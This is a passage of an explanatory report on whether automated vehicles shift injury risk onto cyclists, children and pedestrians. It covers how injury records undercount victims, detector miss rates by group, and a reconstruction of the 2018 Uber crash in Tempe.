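The share of injured cyclists whom the police record depends partly on how they were hurt. In the trauma registry that Amoros and colleagues studied, which covers the area around Lyon, motor vehicles were involved in 31% of injuries to teenage and adult cyclists in towns and 8% of injuries to children aged ten or under. If the two French estimates (34% recorded when a motor vehicle was involved and 2% when none was) applied equally to both groups, the police would record about 12% of the injured teenagers and adults (0.31 × 34%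 + 0.69 × 2%) but only about 5% of the injured children. The police would seem to neglect children, even though they recorded each kind of crash at the same rate for both groups.

The second column is therefore the relevant one for correcting a benchmark of collisions with human-driven cars, and it has the fewest figures. The injuries it leaves out still matter to a city deciding where to clear ice or repair a road. A few could involve cars indirectly, for example when a cyclist swerves to avoid one and falls. A hospital might code that injury as a fall, which would leave it out of the collision count too.

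### Estimating injuries that no file contains

Linking two files reveals injuries that one of them lacks, but some injuries are in neither. Researchers can estimate the number missing from both using capture-recapture, a method developed for counting animals. Biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch a second sample. The share of marked animals in the second sample indicates what share of the population they caught the first time.

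With crash records, the police file serves as the first catch and the hospital file as the second. If n1 people are in the first file, n2 in the second and m in both, the estimated total is

N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose a city's police file lists 40 injured cyclists, its hospital file lists 60, and 24 are in both. The police recorded 24 of the hospital's 60 cyclists, or 40%. If they also recorded 40% of all injured cyclists, about 100 cyclists were injured in total. The two files together contain 76 different people, so about 24 are in neither.

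This calculation assumes that the files are independent, so that being in one does not make a person more or less likely to be in the other. This is usually false, because serious injuries are more likely than minor ones to be recorded in each file. Suppose 50 cyclists are seriously injured and 100 have minor injuries. Each file contains 80% of the serious cases, while the police file has 20% of the minor ones and the hospital file has 30%. If the files are independent within each level of severity, the police list 60 people, the hospital lists 70, and 38 are in both. The formula then gives about 111 cyclists, although the real number is 150. Applying it separately to serious and minor injuries gives the correct totals of 50 and 100.

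People who avoid both hospitals and the police cause the same error, and it is harder to fix because they can't be identified from either file. The estimate will then be too low for the people official records cover worst.

The formula can also overestimate injuries. Applied to San Francisco's totals, it gives about 26,400, compared with 17,211 in the linked files. But people hurt in freeway crashes could not appear in the city police file, and they may have been especially likely to reach the trauma centre. Their missing matches raise the estimate as if the police had overlooked many injuries everywhere. Severity lowers the estimate at the same time, so the net error is unknown.

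Linkage mistakes also distort the estimate. If a misspelled name or a wrong travel mode hid six of the 24 matches in the small example, the estimate would rise from 100 to 133. Good linkage needs staff to do the matching, as well as names and birth dates, which hospitals have to protect. As of 2017, only 19 state-level programmes in the United States linked crash and medical records. In *GDPR-anonymous population overlap estimation*, Bowman, Flannagan and colleagues (2024) explored the overlap between police and ambulance records in Michigan for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. These groups made up 1.2% of people in crashes there in 2022, but 25% of the deaths and suspected serious injuries in police reports.

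### When cyclists and records disagree

*Completeness and accuracy of crash outcome data in a cohort of cyclists* (Tin Tin, Woodward and Ameratunga, 2013) compared linked records with what cyclists in New Zealand remembered. The study followed 2,590 adults who had enrolled in the country's largest mass cycling event. With their consent, the researchers looked for them in insurance claims, hospital discharges, death records and police reports over a median of 4.6 years.

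Tin Tin and colleagues found 120 collisions with motor vehicles. Insurance claims contained 110 of these and police reports 42, with 35 in both, so the simple formula gives an estimated total of 110 × 42 / 35 = 132. The researchers also used the hospital data and fitted models that allowed the files to depend on each other. With these models, they estimated that 24 collisions were missing from every file (95% confidence interval 17 to 32), for a total of about 144. If so, the police recorded 29% of them, even though New Zealand law requires people to report any injury collision with a motor vehicle on a public road.

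By this estimate, the linked files contained 83% of the collisions. The cyclists' own accounts suggest a much lower figure. In a follow-up survey, 55 people said that in the past year they had been in a collision with a motor vehicle that led to an insurance claim, a hospital admission or a police report. The linked files recorded such a collision for only 22 of them. Of the 44 who said the police had been told, ten appeared in the police data.

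Neither source is clearly right. Some people probably remembered an older crash as more recent, or counted a near miss as a collision. But clerks may also have coded collisions as simple falls, and the researchers matched records cautiously, so they may have missed some genuine links. Some people also forgot crashes, since 82 did not mention one that was in the files when the survey asked about crashes of all kinds. Tin Tin and colleagues conclude that the linked data may contain between 40% and 83% of collisions. The participants were also unusual, since they cycled nearly six hours a week on average and more than half had a university degree. Coverage could be worse among people who know less about making a claim.

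### One correction for everyone

Waymo's 32% correction to its human benchmark comes from Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*. They estimate that about 1.04 million of the 3.27 million injury crashes in 2019 were not in police records.

The estimate is based mainly on a telephone survey from 2009 and 2010 of about 2,300 households where someone had recently been in a crash. Safe Home Alabama's summary of the survey, *National Telephone Survey of Reported and Unreported Motor Vehicle Crashes*, says that about 30% of crashes of all kinds went unreported, down from 47% in a similar survey in 1981. The rate may have changed again since 2010.

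The interviewers had collected details only about the respondents' own injuries. To include other people hurt in the same vehicle, Blincoe and colleagues multiplied the earlier estimates of unreported injuries by 1.51. That adjustment does not cover cyclists or pedestrians hit by the vehicle. They estimate that 34% of minor injuries, 27% of moderate ones, 6% of serious ones and none of the most severe go unreported, but they do not break the results down by type of road user. San Francisco's missing critical injuries suggest that zero is too low, although freeway crashes account for some of that gap.

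Assuming that 32% of injuries go unrecorded in every group can bias the comparison in either direction. Suppose that over a certain mileage, human drivers injure 100 cyclists and the police record 34, as in the French estimate for collisions with motor vehicles. A uniform correction divides 34 by 0.68, which gives 50. If an automated fleet injures 20 cyclists over the same mileage and all 20 are recorded, it appears 60% safer than human drivers when it is actually 80% safer.

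With a less safe fleet, the same error could make risk appear to shift onto cyclists when it had not. A fleet that injured 60 cyclists would appear 20% more dangerous than human drivers when compared with the corrected benchmark of 50, although it was actually 40% safer.

The bias reverses for a group with better police coverage. Swedler and colleagues found that national police-based data missed about 16% of non-fatal pedestrian injuries and 37% of cyclist injuries when compared with hospital data. If the police record 84 of every 100 pedestrians whom human drivers injure, the uniform correction raises the benchmark to 124. A fleet that injured 110 pedestrians would then appear 11% safer than human drivers, although it had raised pedestrians' risk by 10%.

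| | Cyclists | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Injured by human drivers | 100 | 100 |
| Recorded by the police | 34 | 84 |
| Benchmark after the uniform correction | 50 | 124 |
| Injured by the automated fleet, all recorded | 20 | 110 |
| How the fleet appears | 60% safer | 11% safer |
| How the fleet really compares | 80% safer | 10% more dangerous |

In general, if h is the share of a group's injuries by human drivers that the police record, u is the share that the correction assumes, and f is the share of the fleet's injuries that its own record contains, then

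apparent ratio = true ratio × f × u / h

Each ratio is the fleet's injuries divided by those of human drivers over the same mileage. For the cyclists, the true ratio is 0.2 and the apparent ratio is 0.2 × 1 × 0.68 / 0.34 = 0.4.

A group-specific correction would replace u with each group's own value of h, but that value is uncertain. If human drivers had 34 cyclist injuries on record, French coverage would imply a total of 100, Toronto's 59% would imply about 58, and the 63% coverage from Swedler and colleagues would imply 54. The fleet that injured 20 cyclists would then be 80%, 65% or 63% safer. An analyst could report this whole range and still conclude that the fleet is safer for cyclists.

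The pedestrian result is less stable. At San Francisco's match rate of 61%, the uniform correction would put the benchmark at 90 instead of 100, making the fleet look worse than it is. At 84% coverage, the correction would make the fleet look better than it is. The 61% and 84% figures come from different kinds of comparison, so it isn't clear which is closer for the streets where a particular fleet drives. Ideally, an analyst would link police and hospital files from the fleet's own city for the same years, and count only collisions with motor vehicles at the same level of severity.

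Comparing only serious injuries is simpler and usually reduces the problem, but it did not in Toronto. There, the police count was a slightly smaller share of hospital admissions than of emergency visits, both for pedestrians and for cyclists in collisions with motor vehicles.

### Injuries missing from the fleet's own record

Now suppose the benchmark of 100 cyclist injuries is correct, but the fleet's record omits half of the cyclists its cars injure. If the cars injure 120 cyclists, the record shows 60. The fleet appears 40% safer for cyclists when it is 20% more dangerous, so the data don't show the real shift in risk.

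US operators must report even crashes far too minor to require a police report, and their cars carry cameras, so for the crashes they notice, their records are probably more complete than police files. But an operator may not learn that someone was hurt. A cyclist might ride away from a light collision and go to a doctor the next morning, or fall while avoiding a car that never touched the bicycle.

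There is some reason to suspect such gaps. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) examined 145 crashes in San Francisco involving automated cars with safety drivers, and found reported injuries in about 16%. It gives underreporting as the most important possible reason for the low share, along with low speeds and attentive safety drivers. The study does not measure how many injuries are missing.

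Analysts can miss more injuries when they read the reports. Jang found 241 crashes in which the operator had filled in the form's injury field, but in 18 of them the written description did not mention an injury. A researcher who relied only on the descriptions would miss about 7% of these injury crashes.

A city could test an operator's record by linking it to hospital and ambulance data, as San Francisco did with its police file. The main difficulty is that hospital files seldom show where a crash happened, let alone whether the car had a driver. In San Francisco, only 18% of the records missing from the police file had a location, and these came from ambulance crews. A cyclist who took a taxi to the hospital would be very hard to match to a particular car unless someone at the hospital asked what had hit them.

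## Do detection systems miss some road users more often than others?

Crash records can reveal a shift of risk only after people have been hurt. Researchers can look for one possible cause earlier by running a detector, the part of the driving software that finds objects in sensor data, on thousands of street images and counting how often it misses each group. On public image sets, detectors miss children much more often than adults and score much lower on cyclists than on cars. Evidence of a gap by skin tone is weaker than early news reports suggested.

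### How a detector is scored

Human annotators draw a box around each pedestrian, car and bicycle in a set of images. The detector then produces its own boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Researchers discard the boxes that score below a chosen threshold and compare the rest with the annotators' boxes.

A detector's box rarely matches the pedestrian's box exactly, so researchers divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. This ratio is called intersection over union (IoU), and an IoU of at least 0.5 usually counts as a detection. Suppose a pedestrian's box is 50 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The IoU is 4,000 / 6,000, or 0.67, so the pedestrian counts as detected. If both boxes were half as wide and half as tall, the same 10-pixel error would give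 an IoU of 0.43, and the pedestrian would count as missed. Some misses among people who appear small in the image may therefore come from the scoring rule.

Every labelled person is either a true positive (TP), whom the detector found, or a false negative (FN), whom it missed. Then

miss rate = FN / (TP + FN)

Recall is 1 minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a real object.

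Lowering the confidence threshold finds more people but also produces more false alarms. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested a small version of YOLOv12, a general-purpose detector. It missed 6% of pedestrians when every box counted as a detection, and 62% when only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.75 counted. A miss rate therefore means little without its threshold, and the same threshold can be stricter for one detector than for another.

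Average precision does not depend on a single threshold. Researchers lower the threshold step by step, plot precision against recall and measure the area under the curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. Averaging this score over all classes gives mean average precision (mAP). Both misses and false alarms lower average precision, so a score of 0.47 for cyclists does not mean that the detector misses 53% of them. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) also reports recall at a fixed threshold, because missing a vulnerable road user is more dangerous than a false alarm.

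Many of the studies use nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 twenty-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. The scenes were recorded with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. *nuScenes* (2019), which introduced the collection, matches predicted boxes to labelled ones by the distance between their centres instead of their overlap, and averages the results for distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. The official scoring also leaves out any object that returned no lidar or radar signal, according to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026). It would therefore not penalise a detector for missing a pedestrian whom neither sensor registered.

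### Comparing two groups

The simplest way to compare two groups is to subtract one group's miss rate from the other's. If a detector misses 44% of children and 24% of adults, the difference is 20 percentage points. Researchers call this the equal opportunity difference. They can't calculate a similar difference for false alarms, because a box with nobody in it can't be assigned to a group.

A significance test shows whether chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. In a very large sample, even a trivial difference passes the test. With 97,000 people in each group and miss rates near 22%, for example, a difference of 0.4 points would be significant at the 5% level. Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore also report an effect size, Cohen's h, which does not depend on the number of people:

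h = 2 × (arcsin √p1 − arcsin √p2)

Here p1 and p2 are the two miss rates. In the example with 97,000 people per group, h would be only about 0.01. The formula also gives more weight to differences near 0% or 100%. A rise from 1% to 5% gives an h of 0.25, while a rise from 48% to 52% gives 0.08. This weighting suits safety work because a rise from 1% to 5% means five times as many misses. Khoshkdahan and colleagues treat values of 0.2 or more as a medium to high impact.

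### Cyclists

Cyclists are rare in the images that detectors learn from. The table uses counts from *NuScenes Dataset*, a description of nuScenes. The last column shows the average number of lidar points per box for each class.

| Class in nuScenes | Labelled boxes | Share of all boxes | Lidar points per box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 493,322 | 42.3% | 77 |
| Adult pedestrians | 208,240 | 17.9% | 10 |
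| Motorcycles | 12,617 | 1.1% | 34 |
| Bicycles | 11,859 | 1.0% | 12 |
| Children | 2,066 | 0.2% | 5 |
| People in wheelchairs | 503 | 0.04% | 24 |
| People on personal mobility devices | 395 | 0.03% | 22 |

Scale AI, which labelled the images, gives the same counts for cars and adults. Katare, Noguero and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Bias for Vulnerable Road Users by Addressing Class Imbalance*, count 17,060 bicycles, or 2.46% of boxes. It is unclear why the bicycle counts differ, but bicycles are rare by either count.

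People riding bicycles are rarer still. Annotators marked 7,331 bicycles and motorcycles as having a rider and 17,345 as having none, so a detector could score fairly well on bicycles by finding the parked ones. The training images of the Waymo Open Dataset, which the robotaxi company released for research, contain about 50,000 cyclist labels and 7.7 million vehicle and pedestrian labels, according to *2nd Place Solution for Waymo Open Dataset Challenge* (2020). That challenge entry used a separate model for cyclists so that the more common classes would not dominate training.

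Katare and colleagues measured how much worse detectors do on cyclists. CenterPoint, a lidar-based detector, had an average precision of 0.80 for cars, 0.69 for pedestrians and 0.47 for cyclists. The researchers then tried to correct the imbalance in the training data by duplicating images of rare classes, removing some images of common ones, and adding rotated and flipped copies. They also weighted each class by the inverse of its share of the labels, so that a mistake on a cyclist counted almost nine times as much during training as a mistake on a pedestrian.

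For an image model called ResNet18, mean IoU across the three groups of vulnerable road users improved from 71.3% to 75.6%. But cyclists benefited less than others. Katare and colleagues call the gains for cyclists minimal on another dataset, Argoverse 2, and low on Waymo's data. In the CenterPoint test, average precision for cyclists fell from 0.47 to 0.45 after rebalancing, and results for cars and pedestrians also got worse.

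Rarity alone can't explain the low scores for cyclists, because motorcyclists are about as rare in nuScenes and detectors do much better on motorcyclists. The preprint of the study, Katare, Noguero and colleagues' *Analyzing and Mitigating Bias for Vulnerable Classes* (2024), gives results for SqueezeNet, a small image model. In normal conditions, its average precision was 78% for motorcyclists and 55% for cyclists. At night, it was 38% for motorcyclists and 7.5% for cyclists, but still 78% for pedestrians.

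Shape is plausibly part of the explanation. A motorcycle is more solid than a bicycle, whose thin frame and wheels let the background show through. In nuScenes, a motorcycle also reflects almost three times as many lidar points as a bicycle on average, though that average isn't adjusted for distance. The exact scores may be unreliable, because the preprint gives ResNet18's IoU for cyclists as 54% in one table and 68% in another.

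Other attempts at rebalancing have worked better for cyclists. *Resolving Class Imbalance for LiDAR-based Object Detector by Dynamic Weight Average* (2022) used KITTI, an older dataset in which 734 of 17,298 training objects are cyclists. Giving each class its own detection component and adding labelled examples to suitable scenes improved the results for cyclists. *Multi-Modal Camera-Based Detection of Vulnerable Road Users* (2025) found that a detector trained only on pedestrians, cyclists, motorcycles and scooters did worse than one also trained on some vehicle classes. The better version had a recall of only 0.46, so it missed more than half of the labelled objects. Its training data contained 580 cyclists, and duplicating them would not have added any new examples.

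### Children, women and people with darker skin

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest comparison of demographic groups. It tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets, covering Europe and the United States. Two annotators labelled each pedestrian as male or female and as a child or an adult, and a third person settled disagreements. One of the datasets already had skin tone labels.

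In the latest version of the paper, the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults on average. The formula above gives an h of about 0.43 for this difference. Every detector missed a higher share of children than adults on every dataset, and the difference was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. These combinations are not independent tests, since all eight detectors were tested on the same 591 children.

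Four of the detectors find many kinds of object, while the other four are designed for pedestrians. The general detectors did better for both age groups but had a larger relative difference between children and adults.

| Average miss rate | General detectors | Pedestrian detectors | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 9% | 38% | 24% |
| Children | 35% | 53% | 44% |
| Children's rate divided by adults' | 3.7 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

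Replacing one of these pedestrian detectors with a general one would typically reduce misses for both adults and children, but by a much larger share for adults. For example, the pedestrian detector PRNet missed 45% of adults and 61% of children, while the general detector Faster R-CNN missed 5% and 26%. Switching from PRNet to Faster R-CNN would remove 88% of the misses among adults and 57% of those among children.

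The most obvious explanation for why detectors miss children more often than adults is that children look smaller. Li and colleagues show that the bounding boxes of children and missed pedestrians both tend to be small, but they do not compare children with adults of the same height in the image. They repeated the test with as few as a fifth of the adults and the difference remained, so it does not depend on the number of adults in the test images. But removing adults at random doesn't change their typical size, so the repeated test can't show whether size is the cause.

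Whether to control for size depends on what a researcher wants to know. A child 1.2 metres tall at a distance of 20 metres looks as tall as a 1.7-metre adult at about 28 metres. Comparing those two would show whether the detector recognises children as well as it recognises adults. Comparing the child with an adult at the same distance is more relevant to the child's safety, because the child's small size is part of the danger. Li and colleagues made neither comparison, since they did not control for distance.

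In the same study, the difference by gender was small overall, with detectors missing 21.52% of women and 20.32% of men. The rates were almost equal during the day. At night the detectors missed 36.57% of women and 33.20% of men, and the difference was significant for six of the eight detectors. Li and colleagues do not establish why, but women in the night images may have been smaller in the frame, farther away or dressed differently.

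Darkness affected some detectors much more than others. The general detectors' average miss rate for adults rose from 8% by day to 13% at night, while the pedestrian detectors' rose from 29% to 63%. Khoshkdahan and colleagues, who used three of the same pedestrian detectors, say theirs were trained on CityPersons, which contains only daytime images. If Li and colleagues used similarly trained versions, a lack of night-time examples probably accounts for much of the difference.

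On average, the difference between four pedestrian detectors' miss rates for children and adults was about the same in rain (21.6 percentage points) as in dry weather (21.3). Li and colleagues suggest that rain may reduce bias, because the difference was no longer statistically significant for three of the detectors. But all the miss rates for children in rain are multiples of 5%, which suggests that there were only about 20 children in that sample. With so few, even a large difference can fail to be statistically significant.

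The results for skin tone changed between versions of the paper. In August 2023, TNW's *Autonomous cars worse at detecting children and dark-skinned pedestrians, study finds* reported that the detectors were 7.5% more accurate for people with lighter skin. In the paper's latest version, the average miss rate is 30.15% for people with lighter skin and 29.71% for people with darker skin, which is not a significant difference. Three of the general detectors showed a significant difference in the other direction, missing people with lighter skin more often by 2 to 4 percentage points.

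This does not rule out a bias against people with darker skin in other systems. The comparison uses one American dataset with 789 labels for darker skin, because the European images contained too few people with darker skin. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 2.8% lower precision for people with darker skin in low light, but Li and colleagues note that the earlier study covered one dataset and two detectors.

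### Pose and occlusion

Khoshkdahan and colleagues studied how people were standing and which parts of their bodies were hidden in a much larger sample of 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The images came with labels for 17 points on each body, such as the ankles and elbows, and for the direction the person was facing. The researchers used these labels to sort pedestrians into groups automatically, then ran eight detectors on the images. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the average miss rate was 22%.

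| Comparison | Difference in miss rate (points) | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|
| Left ankle hidden, compared with visible | 22.7 | 0.55 |
| Legs straight and together, compared with apart or bent | 6.8 | 0.16 |
| Seen from the side, compared with from behind | 6.3 | 0.15 |
| Elbows straight, compared with bent | 4.9 | 0.12 |
| Seen from the side, compared with from the front | 3.0 | 0.07 |

All of these differences were statistically significant, but their sizes varied widely. Hiding the lower body had by far the largest effect, and this often happens when someone stands behind a parked car. A side view had a small effect on average, but it matters because people crossing in front of a car are usually side-on to it.

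Unlike Li and colleagues, Khoshkdahan and colleagues checked whether people's size in the image explained their results, by repeating the analysis with only the people taller than 110 pixels, about half of the sample. Every difference kept its direction, and the average differences between viewing angles changed by less than 1.5 points, so small size does not explain why the detectors missed people seen from the side.

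Occlusion might explain part of the effect of viewing angle. From the side, a person's own body often hides the far arm or leg, and the study counts the hidden joints as occluded. Because it analyses viewing angle and occlusion separately, it can't show how much a side view matters when the same joints are visible.

The researchers also gave the small YOLOv12 model extra training on pedestrians. At the same threshold of 0.25, the difference in miss rate between people with a hidden and a visible left ankle fell from 32.7 to 20.9 points, but the overall miss rate rose from 20% to 23%. A smaller difference between groups therefore doesn't show on its own that a detector has become safer. When the researchers kept every box, the extra training reduced the overall miss rate from 6% to 3%.

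### People the labels leave out

A benchmark can't show that a detector misses one group more often if it scores that group together with others. The standard nuScenes benchmark scores 10 of the 23 labelled classes. It combines adults, children, construction workers and police officers into a single pedestrian class, and nearly all the people in that class are adults. Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*, scored the classes separately. When they trained the CenterPoint detector on all of them, its average precision for children was 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

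That number comes from the standard score, which counts a miss if the detector finds a child but labels the child an adult. The car would still have detected a person, so the number does not mean the detector failed to notice almost every child. Ma and colleagues therefore propose a second score that does not penalise confusion between similar classes. With this kind of partial credit and an improved detector, *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022) reports 16.9 for children and 38.8 for pushchairs. Those scores are still low, so confusion with adults probably isn't the whole problem.

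Labels for cyclists have similar gaps. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) points out that some datasets, such as LLVIP, count cyclists as pedestrians. In a dataset of cyclists, annotators drew one box around a rider and her passenger. A detector trained on such labels may not learn clearly what a cyclist looks like, and a test that uses them can't show whether the detector misses passengers. The training images in the cyclist dataset also include only cyclists who appear fairly large and are almost completely visible.

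Wheelchair users are largely absent from public driving data. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes a collection of more than 17,000 labelled images of people with mobility aids, but they show hospitals and other indoor settings. To get outdoor images, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau filmed student volunteers using wheelchairs, walking frames and canes in a car park (*PMMA*, 2026). They then trained seven detectors on the images.

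The detector with the best overall score had an average precision of 72% for people in self-propelled wheelchairs, 44% for pedestrians without a mobility aid and 9% for people with canes. The detectors often confused people with canes and people without them, so the low score for canes does not mean that they missed the person. The wheelchair result suggests that detectors can detect an unusual shape well when the training data include enough examples, but it doesn't show how well they would do without those examples. None of the volunteers normally used a mobility aid, and the camera was on a four-metre pole, well above the usual view from a car.

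There is less evidence on newer vehicles. The nuScenes class for personal mobility devices, which covers scooters, has 395 boxes, and the data is from 2017 and 2018, before e-scooters were common in many cities. Cargo bikes have no class of their own, so the nuScenes scores would not show if a detector did well on ordinary bicycles but badly on long bicycles carrying children in a box at the front.

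### Do these results apply to cars on the road?

The studies tested public research models, and most of those that compared pedestrians used individual camera images. A driverless car may combine cameras with lidar and radar, track people over time, and run software trained on far more data than any public dataset contains. Its miss rates could be much lower than those in the studies.

Jie Zhang of King's College London, who worked on *Bias Behind the Wheel*, is confident that commercial systems have the same problems. TNW reports that manufacturers do not publish details of their pedestrian detectors but typically base them on the same open-source systems. Li and colleagues note, for example, that the Apollo driving system uses detectors from the YOLO family.

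That reply supports only part of the claim. Two detectors with a similar design can perform very differently if they have learned from different data. Among the eight that Li and colleagues tested, the miss rate for adults ranged from 5% to 45%, so their average is a poor guide to how any particular car will perform. The higher miss rate for children is more likely to carry over, because all eight detectors had it and because children look smaller in the image, which would make them harder for any camera system to detect.

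Adding lidar helps, but small road users are still at a disadvantage. In nuScenes, a child reflects about 5 lidar points on average and an adult about 10. Ma and colleagues say that lidar data are too sparse even for people to recognise small objects such as pushchairs. One recent detector that combines cameras and lidar had an average precision of 79.8 on common classes and 9.2 on rare ones. Ma and colleagues trained a camera detector and a lidar detector separately and merged their results, which raised mean average precision over all classes by 9.9 points compared with that system. Cameras were better at recognising rare objects, and lidar was better at locating them.

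Watching for longer gives the car more chances to find someone it missed at first. But misses in successive images are not independent, because a parked van can hide a child's legs in all of them. Ma and colleagues also caution that safety depends on tracking, prediction and planning as well as detection.

None of these studies measured how often human drivers overlook children, cyclists at night or people behind parked cars, so even a large difference between groups would not show that detection systems shift risk.

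## Does a missed detection lead to a crash?

A detector's mistakes matter only if they change what the car does. The car's software performs several other steps between capturing an image and braking, and each can make up for an earlier mistake or add a new one.

### From the image to the brakes

Suppose a woman steps off the kerb ahead of an automated car. A detector finds her in the sensor data and assigns her to a class, such as pedestrian or cyclist. A tracker links this detection to earlier ones, which gives her speed and direction. A predictor then uses her class and track to estimate her path over the next few seconds. If that path crosses the car's, the planner chooses whether to slow down, steer or carry on.

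A miss in one image usually does little harm because the tracker combines many images, but the miss rate per image does not show whether misses come in long runs. In an invented example, a car processes ten images a second, and each pedestrian is in view for three seconds before the car has to brake. The detector misses adults in 20% of images, at random. It misses children in only 10% of images, but it misses the same one child in ten in every image, because parked cars hide that child's legs the whole time.

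| | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate per image | 20% | 10% |
| Chance of a miss in all 30 images | 0.2^30, effectively zero | 10% |

The detector is twice as good at finding children as adults in single images, but over a whole encounter it misses one child in ten and almost no adults. Poor light, unusual clothing and an unfamiliar shape can also last for a whole encounter, and some groups face them more often than others. Comparing groups image by image can therefore understate the difference in danger.

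Even a short run of misses can cause an injury if it comes at the wrong moment. A car travelling at 25 mph covers about 11 metres a second and needs about 9 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If a pedestrian appears 12 metres ahead and the car starts braking after t seconds, its speed v on reaching the pedestrian is given by

v² = v0² − 2a(d − v0 × t)

Here v0 is the initial speed, a is the braking rate and d is the initial distance. If the result is negative, the car stops in time.

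| Delay before braking | Images missed | Speed on reaching the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 2 | Stops just in time |
| 0.5 seconds | 5 | 13 mph |
| 1 second | 10 | 24 mph |

A more useful figure than the miss rate would be the share of encounters in which the software correctly predicts the person's path in time for the car to stop. A developer could calculate this separately for each group.

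### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman whom its sensors had detected more than five seconds earlier. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its experimental driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the car's data.

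| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class assigned to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between not moving and along the left lane |
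| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the software changed the woman's classification, it stopped using her tracking history, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When the classification stayed the same for a moment, the software treated her as a vehicle or bicycle travelling along its lane. Neither prediction had her crossing the road, which she had been doing since the first detection.

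The software never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the software's design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk, though it might predict such a crossing from a person's speed if it continuously classified them as a pedestrian.

The software first placed her in the left lane 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was about 74 metres from the point of collision. The car could have stopped in about 42 metres, even within its own limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. The sensors therefore detected her in time, but the later steps did not turn those detections into a correct path.

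The design of the braking system then made things worse. By 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding her required harder braking than the system allowed. Uber had programmed a one-second pause for such emergencies because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. The pause was meant to let the software check the hazard or the operator take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the pause began. When it ended, the system still could not prevent the collision within its limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

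Two other safeguards had failed or were missing. The operator had been streaming a television show and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Volvo's emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies.

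Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them, often because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear, and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and the car was travelling slightly above 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system could prevent or soften a collision with a pedestrian.

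The NTSB also found that the woman had crossed unsafely, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement. But people cross away from crosswalks, and here a brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a path. Software that accounts for pedestrians only at crosswalks disadvantages people who cross elsewhere, even if its sensors detect everyone equally well.

This weakness was hard to see in Uber's earlier record. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. In the 18 months before the crash, its fleet had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. No test car hit a pedestrian or cyclist in any of them, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car.

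A detection test might also have missed the problem. If it counted any box around a person as a detection, it would have scored this encounter as a success. Confusing one class with another is a small error only if later steps treat both classes the same way. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when the object's class changes, and to brake as hard as the system's limits allow even when braking cannot prevent a collision.

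### People the car cannot yet see

Even when a detector works well, the car can have too little time to stop. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Hit Child Near Elementary School* (2026). Lorinc writes in the magazine *Western City* that the car detected the girl and braked heavily but still knocked her down, and that she got up and hurried back to the kerb.

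Waymo presented the reduction in impact speed as evidence of a safety benefit. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had shown appropriate caution. The car could have braked well once the child appeared and still have been going too fast beforehand. In the earlier example with 12 metres to spare, a car going 15 mph instead of 25 could start braking a second late and still stop. A planner that slows down beside parked cars near a school can protect children who are hidden from every sensor.

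Researchers studying automated cars often consider people hidden from view. *A systematic review of safety-critical scenarios between automated vehicles and vulnerable road users* (Deshmukh, Wang and colleagues, 2023) collected 47 dangerous scenarios from 39 papers. Ten involved a blocked view, another 13 involved the vehicle's own limits, failures or decisions, and 21 involved human behaviour, mostly that of pedestrians and cyclists. These counts reflect what researchers wrote about, not how often each scenario occurs on the road.

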